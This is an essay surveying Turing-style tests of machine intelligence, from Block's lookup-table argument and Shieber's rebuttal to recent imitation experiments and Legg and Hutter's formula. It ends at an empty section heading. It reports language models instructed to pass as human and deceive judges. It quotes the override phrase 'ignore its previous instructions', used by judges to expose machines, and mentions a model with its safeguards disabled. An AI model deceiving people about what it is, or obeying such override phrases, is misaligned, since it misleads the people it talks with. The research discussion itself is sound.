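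Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement with two comparisons. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because a cold is an infection and he can cough without having one. But nobody can fake fluent Italian through an hour's conversation, because speaking it that well is fluency. Passing a good enough test is sufficient for intelligence if intelligence is like fluency in Italian, but if it is like a cold, something inside the system matters too.

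### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gave the best-known argument that intelligence depends on internal processes as well as behaviour. Block first strengthened the behavioural definition he wanted to refute. Human judges are gullible. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that turned people's remarks into questions, so impressed its inventor's secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Judges may also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

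His argument then runs as follows:

1. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time could therefore list every conversation in which the second party replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the other person's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
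4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types during the hour, so it meets the definition.
5. Yet it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The fifth step is the most open to question, because programmers might seem to supply the intelligence of every machine. Block answers that a machine built to learn and solve problems would work out its own replies, whereas if the lookup machine makes a pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He compares the lookup machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play.

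Block allows that intelligent beings may think differently from people. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds we later discover work very differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up each response.

Jones's trick would also work in the Generalized Turing Test. If A could consult a specimen of B during the test, it could forward every question and copy the answers. Mitropolsky and colleagues prevent this by ending A's access to the specimen before the test begins. A large enough table of B's recorded answers would still pass the test and count as at least as intelligent as B, even though it could solve only the problems in its records.

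### Why the universe is too small for the table

Block considered the objection that his table would be impossibly large. He estimated roughly that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He thought the machine might still be physically possible. If matter somewhere can be divided without limit, for instance, the table could fit into a space the size of a head. But his main reply was that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case, so a conceivable machine is enough to refute it.

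Shieber agrees that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that it can provide statistical evidence so strong that the remaining doubt has no practical importance. His model is the interactive proof, in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions that a cheat could answer only by luck. For example, if a friend claims they can tell two brands of cola apart, you can test them by secretly tossing a coin to choose which one to pour. Someone who was only guessing would get twenty in a row right about once in a million times.

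To apply this to conversation, suppose we count a machine as having the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If we draw *k* sequences at random, the probability that a machine without the capacity would respond sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.

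The second part of the argument concerns how many entries a lookup table would need. The table must have a separate entry for every sequence it can handle, so handling half of all sequences requires at least half as many entries as there are sequences. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> plausible texts of *n* characters.

Shieber then estimates how much the universe could store. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, since storing information more finely would create a black hole. The universe has a volume of at most about 10<sup>79</sup> cubic metres, so it could hold 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>. Since 2<sup>670</sup> is larger than 10<sup>200</sup>, a table for texts of 670 characters, or about 140 words, would not fit in the universe. People speak that many words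 in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, a table for texts of 800 words would not fit. Another physical argument, which Shieber also uses in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), lowers the limit to about 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Shieber points out that this limit holds however finely matter can be divided, which answers Block's suggestion about the size of the table.

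Block had anticipated a rule against methods whose demands grow exponentially. He objected that such a rule is a condition on what happens inside the machine, which is what he had argued for, and that human thinking might break it too. Shieber replies that forbidding a table of exponential size amounts to forbidding memorisation, and that a judge can check this through conversation, given the physical limits on storage. This is a good answer for machines that could exist.

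The same count shows that language models are not tables of Block's kind. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits. There are more plausible texts of 37 characters, the length of a short question, than there are bits in the model. If the model responds sensibly to much longer messages chosen at random, it cannot be retrieving whole replies from a list.

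Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that passing proves intelligence. The count does not rule out a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's, a mixture Block also describes.

### A judge with predictable questions

Shieber's odds depend on a judge who chooses questions at random and keeps them secret. If a questioner stays with topics the programmers have prepared, the conversation may look impressive but proves nothing. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo", and warns that someone who only reads the transcript cannot tell it from a real test.

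A language model acting as judge could produce something similar without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the judge, B, always chooses from the same 100 questions at each turn and decides after three questions. A table then needs 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 replies. At 200 words each, they take up a little over a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. The table would repeat its replies across conversations, but no judge would notice because each is a new instance with no memory of the others.

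The table can also have gaps. Suppose it contains B's recorded answers for a fraction *c* of the conversations that the judge would hold with a real B, and fails completely in the rest. In the conversations it covers, the judge accepts the table as often as it accepts B, so the table's distinguishing advantage is at most ½ (1 − *c*). A table that covers 90% of conversations passes at ε = 0.05, and one that covers 80% passes at ε = 0.10. A table can therefore pass despite failing on rare questions, which are the ones most likely to expose it.

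With ten questions instead of three, the table would need about 10<sup>20</sup> replies, far too many to store. No judge in the nine-model experiment went beyond ten rounds. Some of their questions seem easy to anticipate, such as what the partner liked most about being an AI, while others depended on the partner's last answer. Mitropolsky and colleagues did not measure how often judges repeated themselves. A researcher could measure this by starting the same judge several thousand times and counting how many of its questions recur.

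The nine models were not lookup tables, so this gap does not cast doubt on the results. But the astronomical odds that Shieber calculated for random questions do not apply to a pass in such an experiment.

Adding randomness to the questions would help the judge detect a lookup table. A single sum of two random numbers of 100 or so digits would defeat any table that fits in the universe, because about 200 random digits carry 670 bits. But a pocket-calculator program could answer it, so the judge would also have to vary the substance of the questions, for example by building each one around a randomly chosen situation that calls for several kinds of knowledge.

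### The Chinese room

In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out answers that seem to come from a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since a computer also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

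The main reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a brain understands English though no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand. His critics reply that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't.

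Neither side has a neutral way to settle this. Shieber considers it "an article of faith" that manipulating symbols could never amount to intelligence. Block has also argued against Searle, but in one paper he describes a robot that calculates what your mind would do next, and he doubts that the robot thinks. Shieber found that example hard to distinguish from Searle's, and reports that Block later said it went too far.

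Searle's argument matters less when a test compares two programs. If he is right, no language model understands anything, but one may still solve many problems that another cannot, and a test could rank them on that basis. The argument becomes important when a machine passes for a person and someone concludes that it thinks as a person does.

### Matching the brain as well as the behaviour

In 2016 Poggio thought that outward behaviour was not enough to answer the question he was asking. He and Meyers proposed Turing++ Questions, in which a model sees an image and has to say who is there, what they are doing and why. Researchers would compare its answers with people's, and its internal stages with recordings from human and monkey brains responding to the same images. Poggio and Meyers also wanted the model to match the way children's abilities develop. They proposed these comparisons partly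 to make sure that a model was not "just faking the output of a human brain" with a giant lookup table.

Their most advanced example was recognising faces. Cells in one patch of a macaque's visual cortex respond to a particular face from a particular angle. Cells in an intermediate patch that respond to one view of a face tend to respond to its mirror image too. Cells in another patch respond to the same individual from a much wider range of angles. A program with no corresponding stages might name every face correctly and still be a poor explanation of how monkeys or people recognise faces.

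In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of requirement into a statistical test. No two brains respond identically, so the differences between brains determine how different a model may be. Researchers record how several people or animals respond to the same material, then calculate how far each one's responses are from the others' and how far the model's responses are from each of theirs. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Feather, Khosla and colleagues apply the same standard to behaviour.

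This replaces a threshold chosen by judgement, such as ε, with the measured variation between individuals. However, with few animals or noisy recordings, the statistical test may miss a real difference. Feather and colleagues report that a model came close to the standard on one widely used set of recordings of monkeys recognising objects. Models were much further from human behaviour when they had to predict what would happen next in a moving scene.

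A match with the brain would be far too strict as a general definition of intelligence. Block's Martians would fail it, and so would a machine that was better than people at everything. Feather and colleagues propose it as a test of whether a system is a good model of the brain, not as a definition of intelligence, and they note that superhuman performance would itself show that a system is not brain-like. Block's argument requires much less, since a system can avoid mere lookup without resembling a brain at all.

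The test that Poggio helped to develop in 2026 sets no requirements for how a system works internally. The first abstract of *The Generalized Turing Test* offered a "notion of relative intelligence" that does not depend on a particular task or dataset. Ten years earlier, Poggio and Meyers had called the question of what intelligence is "kind of ill-posed", because it has infinitely many answers. They limited themselves to human intelligence and left other kinds to engineers.

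The two proposals are therefore compatible, but Poggio does not appear to have said publicly how they fit together, and the 2026 paper does not cite the earlier one. The closest recent statement is in a January 2026 interview, *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, which Poggio directs. In it, Poggio says that AI is between engineering and theory, and compares it to the study of electricity after Volta's battery but before Maxwell's theory. Poggio evidently still regards building useful AI and understanding it as different achievements.

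### Questions that only one kind of being can answer

Passing the Turing test may not be quite enough for intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that it is not necessary either. He imagines islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They decide that a machine can fly only if its radar track is indistinguishable from a seagull's. Aeroplanes and bats would fail this test, even though both can fly.

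French compared Turing's test to a test for flight that only seagulls can pass. Growing up in a human body and a human culture gives people countless unconscious associations, which he calls subcognitive. An interrogator can probe these by asking, for example, how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. No reference book gives the answer, but people's ratings tend to agree, and the interrogator can survey some people in advance. The interrogator can also measure reaction times, because people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly just after seeing "bread". French concluded that nothing, however intelligent, could pass a searching test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

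Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, which weakens French's assumption that only a human life could supply these associations. But the point about aeroplanes and seagulls still stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this point is no objection to Turing, because he claimed only that passing the test gives good grounds for attributing intelligence.

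The Generalized Turing Test also has subcognitive questions, so the seagull problem takes a different form for each target. In one conversation, Opus asked its partner to complete a sentence about the most interesting thing about being an AI, in whatever way felt most natural and "without overthinking it". Only familiarity with Claude helps in answering this. When Gemini had to imitate Grok, it joked that inflation ought to raise 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything, to 420.

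The defence of Turing does not fully apply to the newer test, where failures also count. At ε = 0.05, for example, GPT-5.4 ranked above Opus partly because Opus failed to pass as GPT-5.4. If a system can fail merely because it lacks information about another's habits, such a ranking may be weak evidence of which is more able.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI research should aim to understand intelligence and to build machines that extend human abilities, and that making machines pass for people contributes little to either aim. This objection applies only partly to the proposal by Mitropolsky and colleagues, whose machines need not imitate people but must still imitate some agent, B. If B regularly makes a certain mistake in probability, a perfect imitator has to make it too, and one that corrects the mistake may be distinguishable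 from B.

### A more able system that fails

Suppose a new system, S, can solve every problem that B can solve and thousands that B can't, but has never encountered B or anything B wrote. S answers the technical questions correctly but gets the questions about taste wrong, so B recognises it as an impostor. B can't pass for S either, because it can't solve S's problems. The test therefore leaves them unranked, even though S is far more able.

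Letting S question a specimen of B solves much of this problem. An able system should soon notice that B likes lists or avoids jokes, and could then predict many answers it has not seen. It cannot infer arbitrary details, such as a password, and may have to ask about each one. If S predicts B's answer to each question of taste correctly 90% of the time, it gets five in a row right 59% of the time, but 20 in a row only 12% of the time. A judge who asks enough questions could therefore still expose S, unless real Bs also vary so much that the judge has to tolerate a few surprising answers.

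Access to a specimen does not help if S knows exactly how B would answer but refuses to pretend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical machines that refuse to lie on moral grounds, which an interrogator could identify by asking "Are you a machine?". The corresponding question in the newer test is whether the partner is the same model as the judge. Some models already have difficulty maintaining the pretence. Opus admitted to Gemini that it was not Gemini, and then wrote a haiku, on request, about being Claude "beneath the veil".

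The Turing score would heavily penalise such a system. If S never fooled anyone but judged perfectly, its fooling score would be 0 and its distinguishing score 1, giving it a Turing score of 0.50. In the nine-model experiment, that would rank below Grok 4.20 and just above Mistral Large.

Block's definition deals with refusal better because it concerns what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. His examples include a machine that could act intelligently but has been programmed to believe that this is not in its interest. By the same reasoning, S is at least as intelligent as B if it *could* reply as B would. But an experimenter who sees only refusals has no evidence of what S could do.

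A small change to the instructions might provide that evidence. The experimenter could ask S to predict B's replies, without claiming to be B, and tell the judge that some replies may be predictions. A system that objected to lying might accept this task, as an honest novelist can write dialogue for a liar. The change would not help if the system also refused to predict B's replies, and the test would still reward knowledge of B's habits.

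### Passing the test and being conscious

Even a system that passed every test of this kind might feel nothing. The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara distinguished intelligence from consciousness in a talk in Turin, reported in Quotidiano Piemontese's *Non solo AI, ma coscienze artificiali* (2026). If intelligence means recognising patterns and solving problems, computers already excel at it. Consciousness is the capacity to feel, which he thinks today's language models lack. Consciousness may also exist without much intelligence, since he finds it plausible that even a bee has experiences.

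In an essay in *Nature*, Block and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi argued that present AI systems are not conscious, and may never be if development continues on its current path. According to il Giornale's *Nature: "Le IA non sono coscienti e forse non lo saranno mai"*, however, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that models which handle several kinds of input, such as images and text, already have subjective experiences. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious".

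More conversation with the models would probably not lead these people to agree, because their theories differ about what consciousness depends on. Tononi's integrated information theory ties it to a system's physical structure, so one machine could be conscious and another not, even if they gave identical answers. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects within a system. They can accept that a machine organised like a person would be conscious, but its answers alone would not show that it was organised that way, since Block's lookup table gives sensible answers with almost no internal organisation.

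Poggio also separates intelligence from consciousness. The full title of CBMM's recorded interview *DeepMind CEO's Former Mentor* gives his view of AI as "Intelligent, Not Conscious". He may once have thought the two were more closely linked. According to a machine-written summary by Summify of his 2019 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he believed that a machine might need consciousness to pass a true Turing test. On that view, passing would be some evidence of consciousness.

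Mitropolsky's argument for the criterion is harder to reconcile with this separation. Mitropolsky holds that two situations nobody can tell apart "by any means whatsoever" are one and the same. If that applied to a machine nobody could tell from a person in conversation, the machine would be conscious because the person is. Poggio can avoid this conclusion by counting the study of a system's internal workings as one of the means of telling the two apart, as his Turing++ Questions did.

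## Tests in which machines try to pass as human

The Generalized Turing Test only ranks systems against one another. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not say where in the ranking intelligence becomes general, so the best of nine models might still fall well short of AGI. Humans could provide that threshold, since they are the usual standard of general intelligence. If people are both the target and the judges, the test becomes roughly Turing's own, and a machine that passes is, as far as people can tell, at least as intelligent as a person.

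The fit is not exact, because people are not copies of each other as two instances of a language model are. A human judge can ask only whether a partner is a person, not whether it is "the same as me". Because people vary enormously, the imitator can choose which sort of person to be, and this choice mattered a great deal.

### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen reported the best-known experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Everyone played four games as judge and four as the hidden person,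 without learning whether any verdict was right.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B and the 1960s program ELIZA. The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and added background such as recent news. The longer set also described a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it did best of five prompts in an earlier trial. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

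| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This makes passing easier when there are few games, because a real difference is harder to detect. LLaMA with the persona won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 55%. ELIZA's poor results show that the judges were at least paying attention. GPT-4.5 with the persona won well over 50% of its games in both groups, so its pass did not depend on the number of games being small.

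Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time was much less demanding. GPT-4.5 met it without the persona, as judges were right in 64% of games. Even ELIZA missed it by only seven points, with judges right 77% of the time.

### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

Judges correctly identified the person in only 27% of games with GPT-4.5, an advantage of −0.23. If they had found no difference between the two, they would have been right about half the time. They had noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing every verdict would have made 73% of them correct.

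On this measure, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to tell from a person. Its success rate was 14 percentage points from one half without the persona and 23 points with it. LLaMA's success rate with the persona was only 6 points from one half, but that figure averages two groups that erred in opposite directions.

Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine may fit their idea of a person better than most people do. They add that people also differ in how well they fit it, so some real participants would probably win most of their games too. This is a good defence of calling 73% a pass, since nobody would say that a student had failed the test by being unusually convincing. But it also makes the pass less impressive, because GPT-4.5 played one well-chosen character against many different people and did not reproduce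 the variety of human behaviour. A judge who met the same slangy introvert ten times, and was told each time that it was the machine, might soon recognise it.

Removing the persona halved the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human, though the model was just as good at mathematics and programming as before. Without a persona, GPT-4o, which can write working software, did no better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen answer the complaint that the models needed help to pass by pointing out that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the persona into the model. The comparison still shows that success depends heavily on conversational style. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so on their own.

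The judges' questions also tested little of what Turing had in mind. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style or the flow of the conversation. One of the most reliable reasons for calling a partner human was that the partner did not know something "any AI should know". To pass, a very knowledgeable machine therefore has to hide part of its ability, which the test then cannot measure. Jones and Bergen accept that the test may measure humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

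### Differences that people overlook

A judge can fail to tell a machine from a person because their answers don't differ, or because the judge misses the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each of 3,824 human judges then saw one human answer beside one machine answer and had to pick out either the machine's answer or the person's.

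People found GPT-5 harder to detect than GPT-4. On a scale where guessing scores 0, judges looking for the machine's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. But GPT-5's answers still differed from people's. A simple statistical model using 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source correctly for 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 itself scored 2.09 as a judge. Human judges still relied on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's but did not distinguish GPT-5's.

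It might seem that replacing human judges with better ones would repair Turing's test. This experiment suggests otherwise, because Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers. The differences that remained were largely matters of writing style, such as GPT-5's denser punctuation and rarer typing errors. A judge who uses them would reject a machine for typing too neatly. (GPT-5 had no instruction to sound human, so a model trying to pass might remove many of these traces.)

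In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found a similar gap between people and simple programs on a wider range of tasks. Their study, from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three involved vision (naming an image's main colour, listing the objects in it and predicting where people would look). In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether answers came from a person or a machine.

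The study's main measure averages how often judges recognise human answers and how often they recognise machine answers. This equals *p*(A,B) in the Generalized Turing Test. It was 57% for captions, 53% for word associations and 57% for conversations, so the human judges' advantage was between 0.03 and 0.07. A basic classifier reached about 78% on captions without seeing the images, and 66% on conversations although it read only one sentence at a time.

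However, the classifiers had learned from many labelled examples. When Zhang and colleagues limited them to the few examples that people had received in a training session, people did better than the classifiers on captions and about equally well on conversations. In the eye-movement task, people had little idea what to look for and did no better than chance at spotting eye movements that the researchers had taken from one image and laid over another, so a machine that deceives them has not shown that it sees as people do.

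Skill at imitation had little connection with ordinary measures of performance. Among image-captioning programs, for example, GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but judges found BLIP harder to tell from a person. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for captioning and with only a few models, so it does not establish how imitation and ability are related in general. It is consistent with the San Diego result, in which changing a model's persona doubled its success without changing its ability.

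### When the experts are no better than chance

Writing good examination questions takes more expertise than making small talk. For *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected game-theory problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others. Another model then rewrote every problem in the same style while keeping its content, a control that the nine-model experiment lacked. The judges were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. Each classified 40 problems and earned 50 cents for every correct answer.

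On average, the judges were right 50.9% of the time, and their individual scores varied no more than guessing would produce. Golub and colleagues pooled all 2,680 verdicts and compared the true labels with random relabellings of the problems. They estimated a 1.4% probability of getting so good a result by chance. The 50.9% average is not strong evidence on its own, because independent guesses would produce a score at least that high about 18% of the time.

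Two narrower analyses provide firmer evidence. Among judges who also saw a worked solution and felt at least moderately confident, 53.4% of verdicts were correct, a result that chance would produce about 6 times in 10,000. A statistical classifier using nine measurable features was right 67% to 70% of the time.

The most useful feature for telling the problems apart was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Professors' problems required more reasoning for each line of set-up than GPT-5's. This difference is relevant to how well GPT-5 does the job, unlike the absence of typing errors. No single student could reliably notice it, but a university that took all its problems from GPT-5 would give its students a somewhat different education.

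### Judging from transcripts, and by machine

In Turing's test, the judge both asks the questions and gives the verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones separated these roles by asking 50 people to judge transcripts of earlier games, in which each original judge had talked to a single partner. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, a difference small enough to be chance. The readers judged GPT-4o with a slangy persona to be human 84% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human.

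In the Harvard study, live questioning seemed to matter far more. Judges who read recorded conversations did little better than chance, but those who questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live were right every time. The two results are compatible, since Rathi's readers saw conversations in which somebody had been trying to expose a machine, while most of the Harvard recordings were ordinary chats on set topics. Probing questions may help anyone who reads the answers. The model also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards they had disabled, judges began to make mistakes, though fewer in longer conversations.

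Machines have improved quickly as judges. GPT-4o was right about only 49% of the transcripts in Rathi's study, because it called 81% of partners human. GPT-5 comfortably beat people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, although comparing two written answers is easier than assessing one conversation. AI judges still did worse than people on speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue that shares its title with the game-theory paper. The nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since turned 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games into a fixed test for comparing new AI judges on the same material.

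### Longer and harder games

The five-minute games in San Diego typically contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games lasting 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges still mistook the models using the same persona for the human more often than not, choosing GPT-5 in 59% of games and LLaMA in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. However, the judges were again members of the public with no training and no reward for being right. In the first experiment, the most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few people thought of doing either. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, paying for correct verdicts, letting judges practise with feedback and extending the games to several hours.

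*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test held in Finnish, a less widely spoken language that might be expected to expose a machine. The organisers predicted that judges would do better than chance, but in 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model met the researchers' preset criterion for passing, though with so few games the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which everyone both judged and was judged. Some participants mistook models for people.

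*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine must pass for one particular person in front of someone who knows that person. This is closer to the Generalized Turing Test, because the imitator can no longer choose a convenient character. The researchers built a system from ten years of one co-author's private messages and recruited 20 of the co-author's friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, judges preferred the system to a friend imitating the co-author. They preferred the real co-author to the system in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

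The rules also protected the imitators. The players had to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions unrelated to it. Without that rule, a friend could expose an imitator by asking about something only the real person would know, such as last year's birthday present.

### Why passing did not settle whether AGI had come

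These experiments show that a language model can take a stranger's place in a short conversation without the other person noticing. This matters for fraud, propaganda and trust online. Treating this ability as a criterion for AGI, however, leads to odd conclusions. AGI would have arrived by early 2025, with GPT-4.5, and LLaMA-3.1-405B would also qualify. Whether GPT-4.5 counted as generally intelligent would depend on whether its instructions told it to play an introvert who uses slang.

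One response is that the tests were too easy. Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing test, only many tests that resemble it, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them before many judges. Rapaport contrasts credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and take their partner at face value, with incredulous ones, who know what experts expect of intelligence and probe for what is missing. The public has largely accepted language models as intelligent, but incredulous judges generally have not. The San Diego games consisted mainly of friendly conversation, so they give little indication of how the same models would do under expert questioning.

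Rapaport compares the test to a television cooking contest, where the winner depends partly on the judges' tastes, and he does not think stricter judging would reveal a hidden fact about the machine. On this view, whether to call a system intelligent is partly a decision about how to treat it, and passing the test does not show whether we should trust what it says. If he is right, two judges could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the system is AGI, and no further discovery would prove either wrong. They could still find out whether it can diagnose a disease or keep a company's accounts, but only by giving it those tasks.

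The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a test of this more practical kind, partly because he thinks AGI has become a term of hype. In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled person to do on a computer with internet access. Blockchain News' *Andrew Ng Proposes Turing-AGI Test in 2026* gives call-centre work as an example. The machine has to do the work as well as the skilled person, without knowing the task in advance.

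Despite its name, this test judges the quality of a machine's work more than its ability to imitate a person, so the machine has no reason to fake typing errors or hide its speed. The task need only be one that the developers could not prepare for. A reader on the DeepLearning.AI forum, in *The Batch*, doubted that any task a human judge designs could be new enough to rule out reliance on familiar patterns, but skilled people rely on them too. Breadth is harder to test. A machine that handles calls well for three days has shown that it can learn one job, but the judge would have to set many different jobs before concluding that its ability was general.

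## Intelligence as success across environments and as efficient learning

Any test built from chosen jobs raises the question of why the judge chose those jobs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided the choice by including every task that a computer could set. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula.

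An environment is anything that exchanges signals with an agent in turns. The agent sends an action, such as a chess move, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. It has to work that out from the rewards, like a dog whose owner trains it with treats. The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π,μ).

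- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in that environment, on average.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
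- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, because nothing guarantees that the situations an agent will meet are simple.

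### A case with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. In "Up", the agent earns 2<sup>−*k*</sup> in round *k* if it chooses "up" rather than "down". In "Alternate", adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter, it earns the same amount if its choice differs from its previous one. The third environment is chess. The program lengths in the table are invented, and a real description of chess would be much longer.

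| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Stubborn agent | Learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.0000009 |

The stubborn agent always chooses "up". The learner chooses "up" first, continues with it if that earns a reward, and otherwise starts alternating. In "Alternate" it misses only the first round, which is worth one half. Its universal intelligence is therefore 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.5 = 0.156. The chess program scores far below the other two, although it is the only one that does anything difficult. Legg and Hutter likewise consider Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, too narrow to have general intelligence.

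The weights also have drawbacks. A program describing a hospital ward would be enormously long, so an agent that was hopeless at nursing would lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Like the Generalized Turing Test, the scale has no threshold at which intelligence becomes general.

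### Why nobody can calculate it

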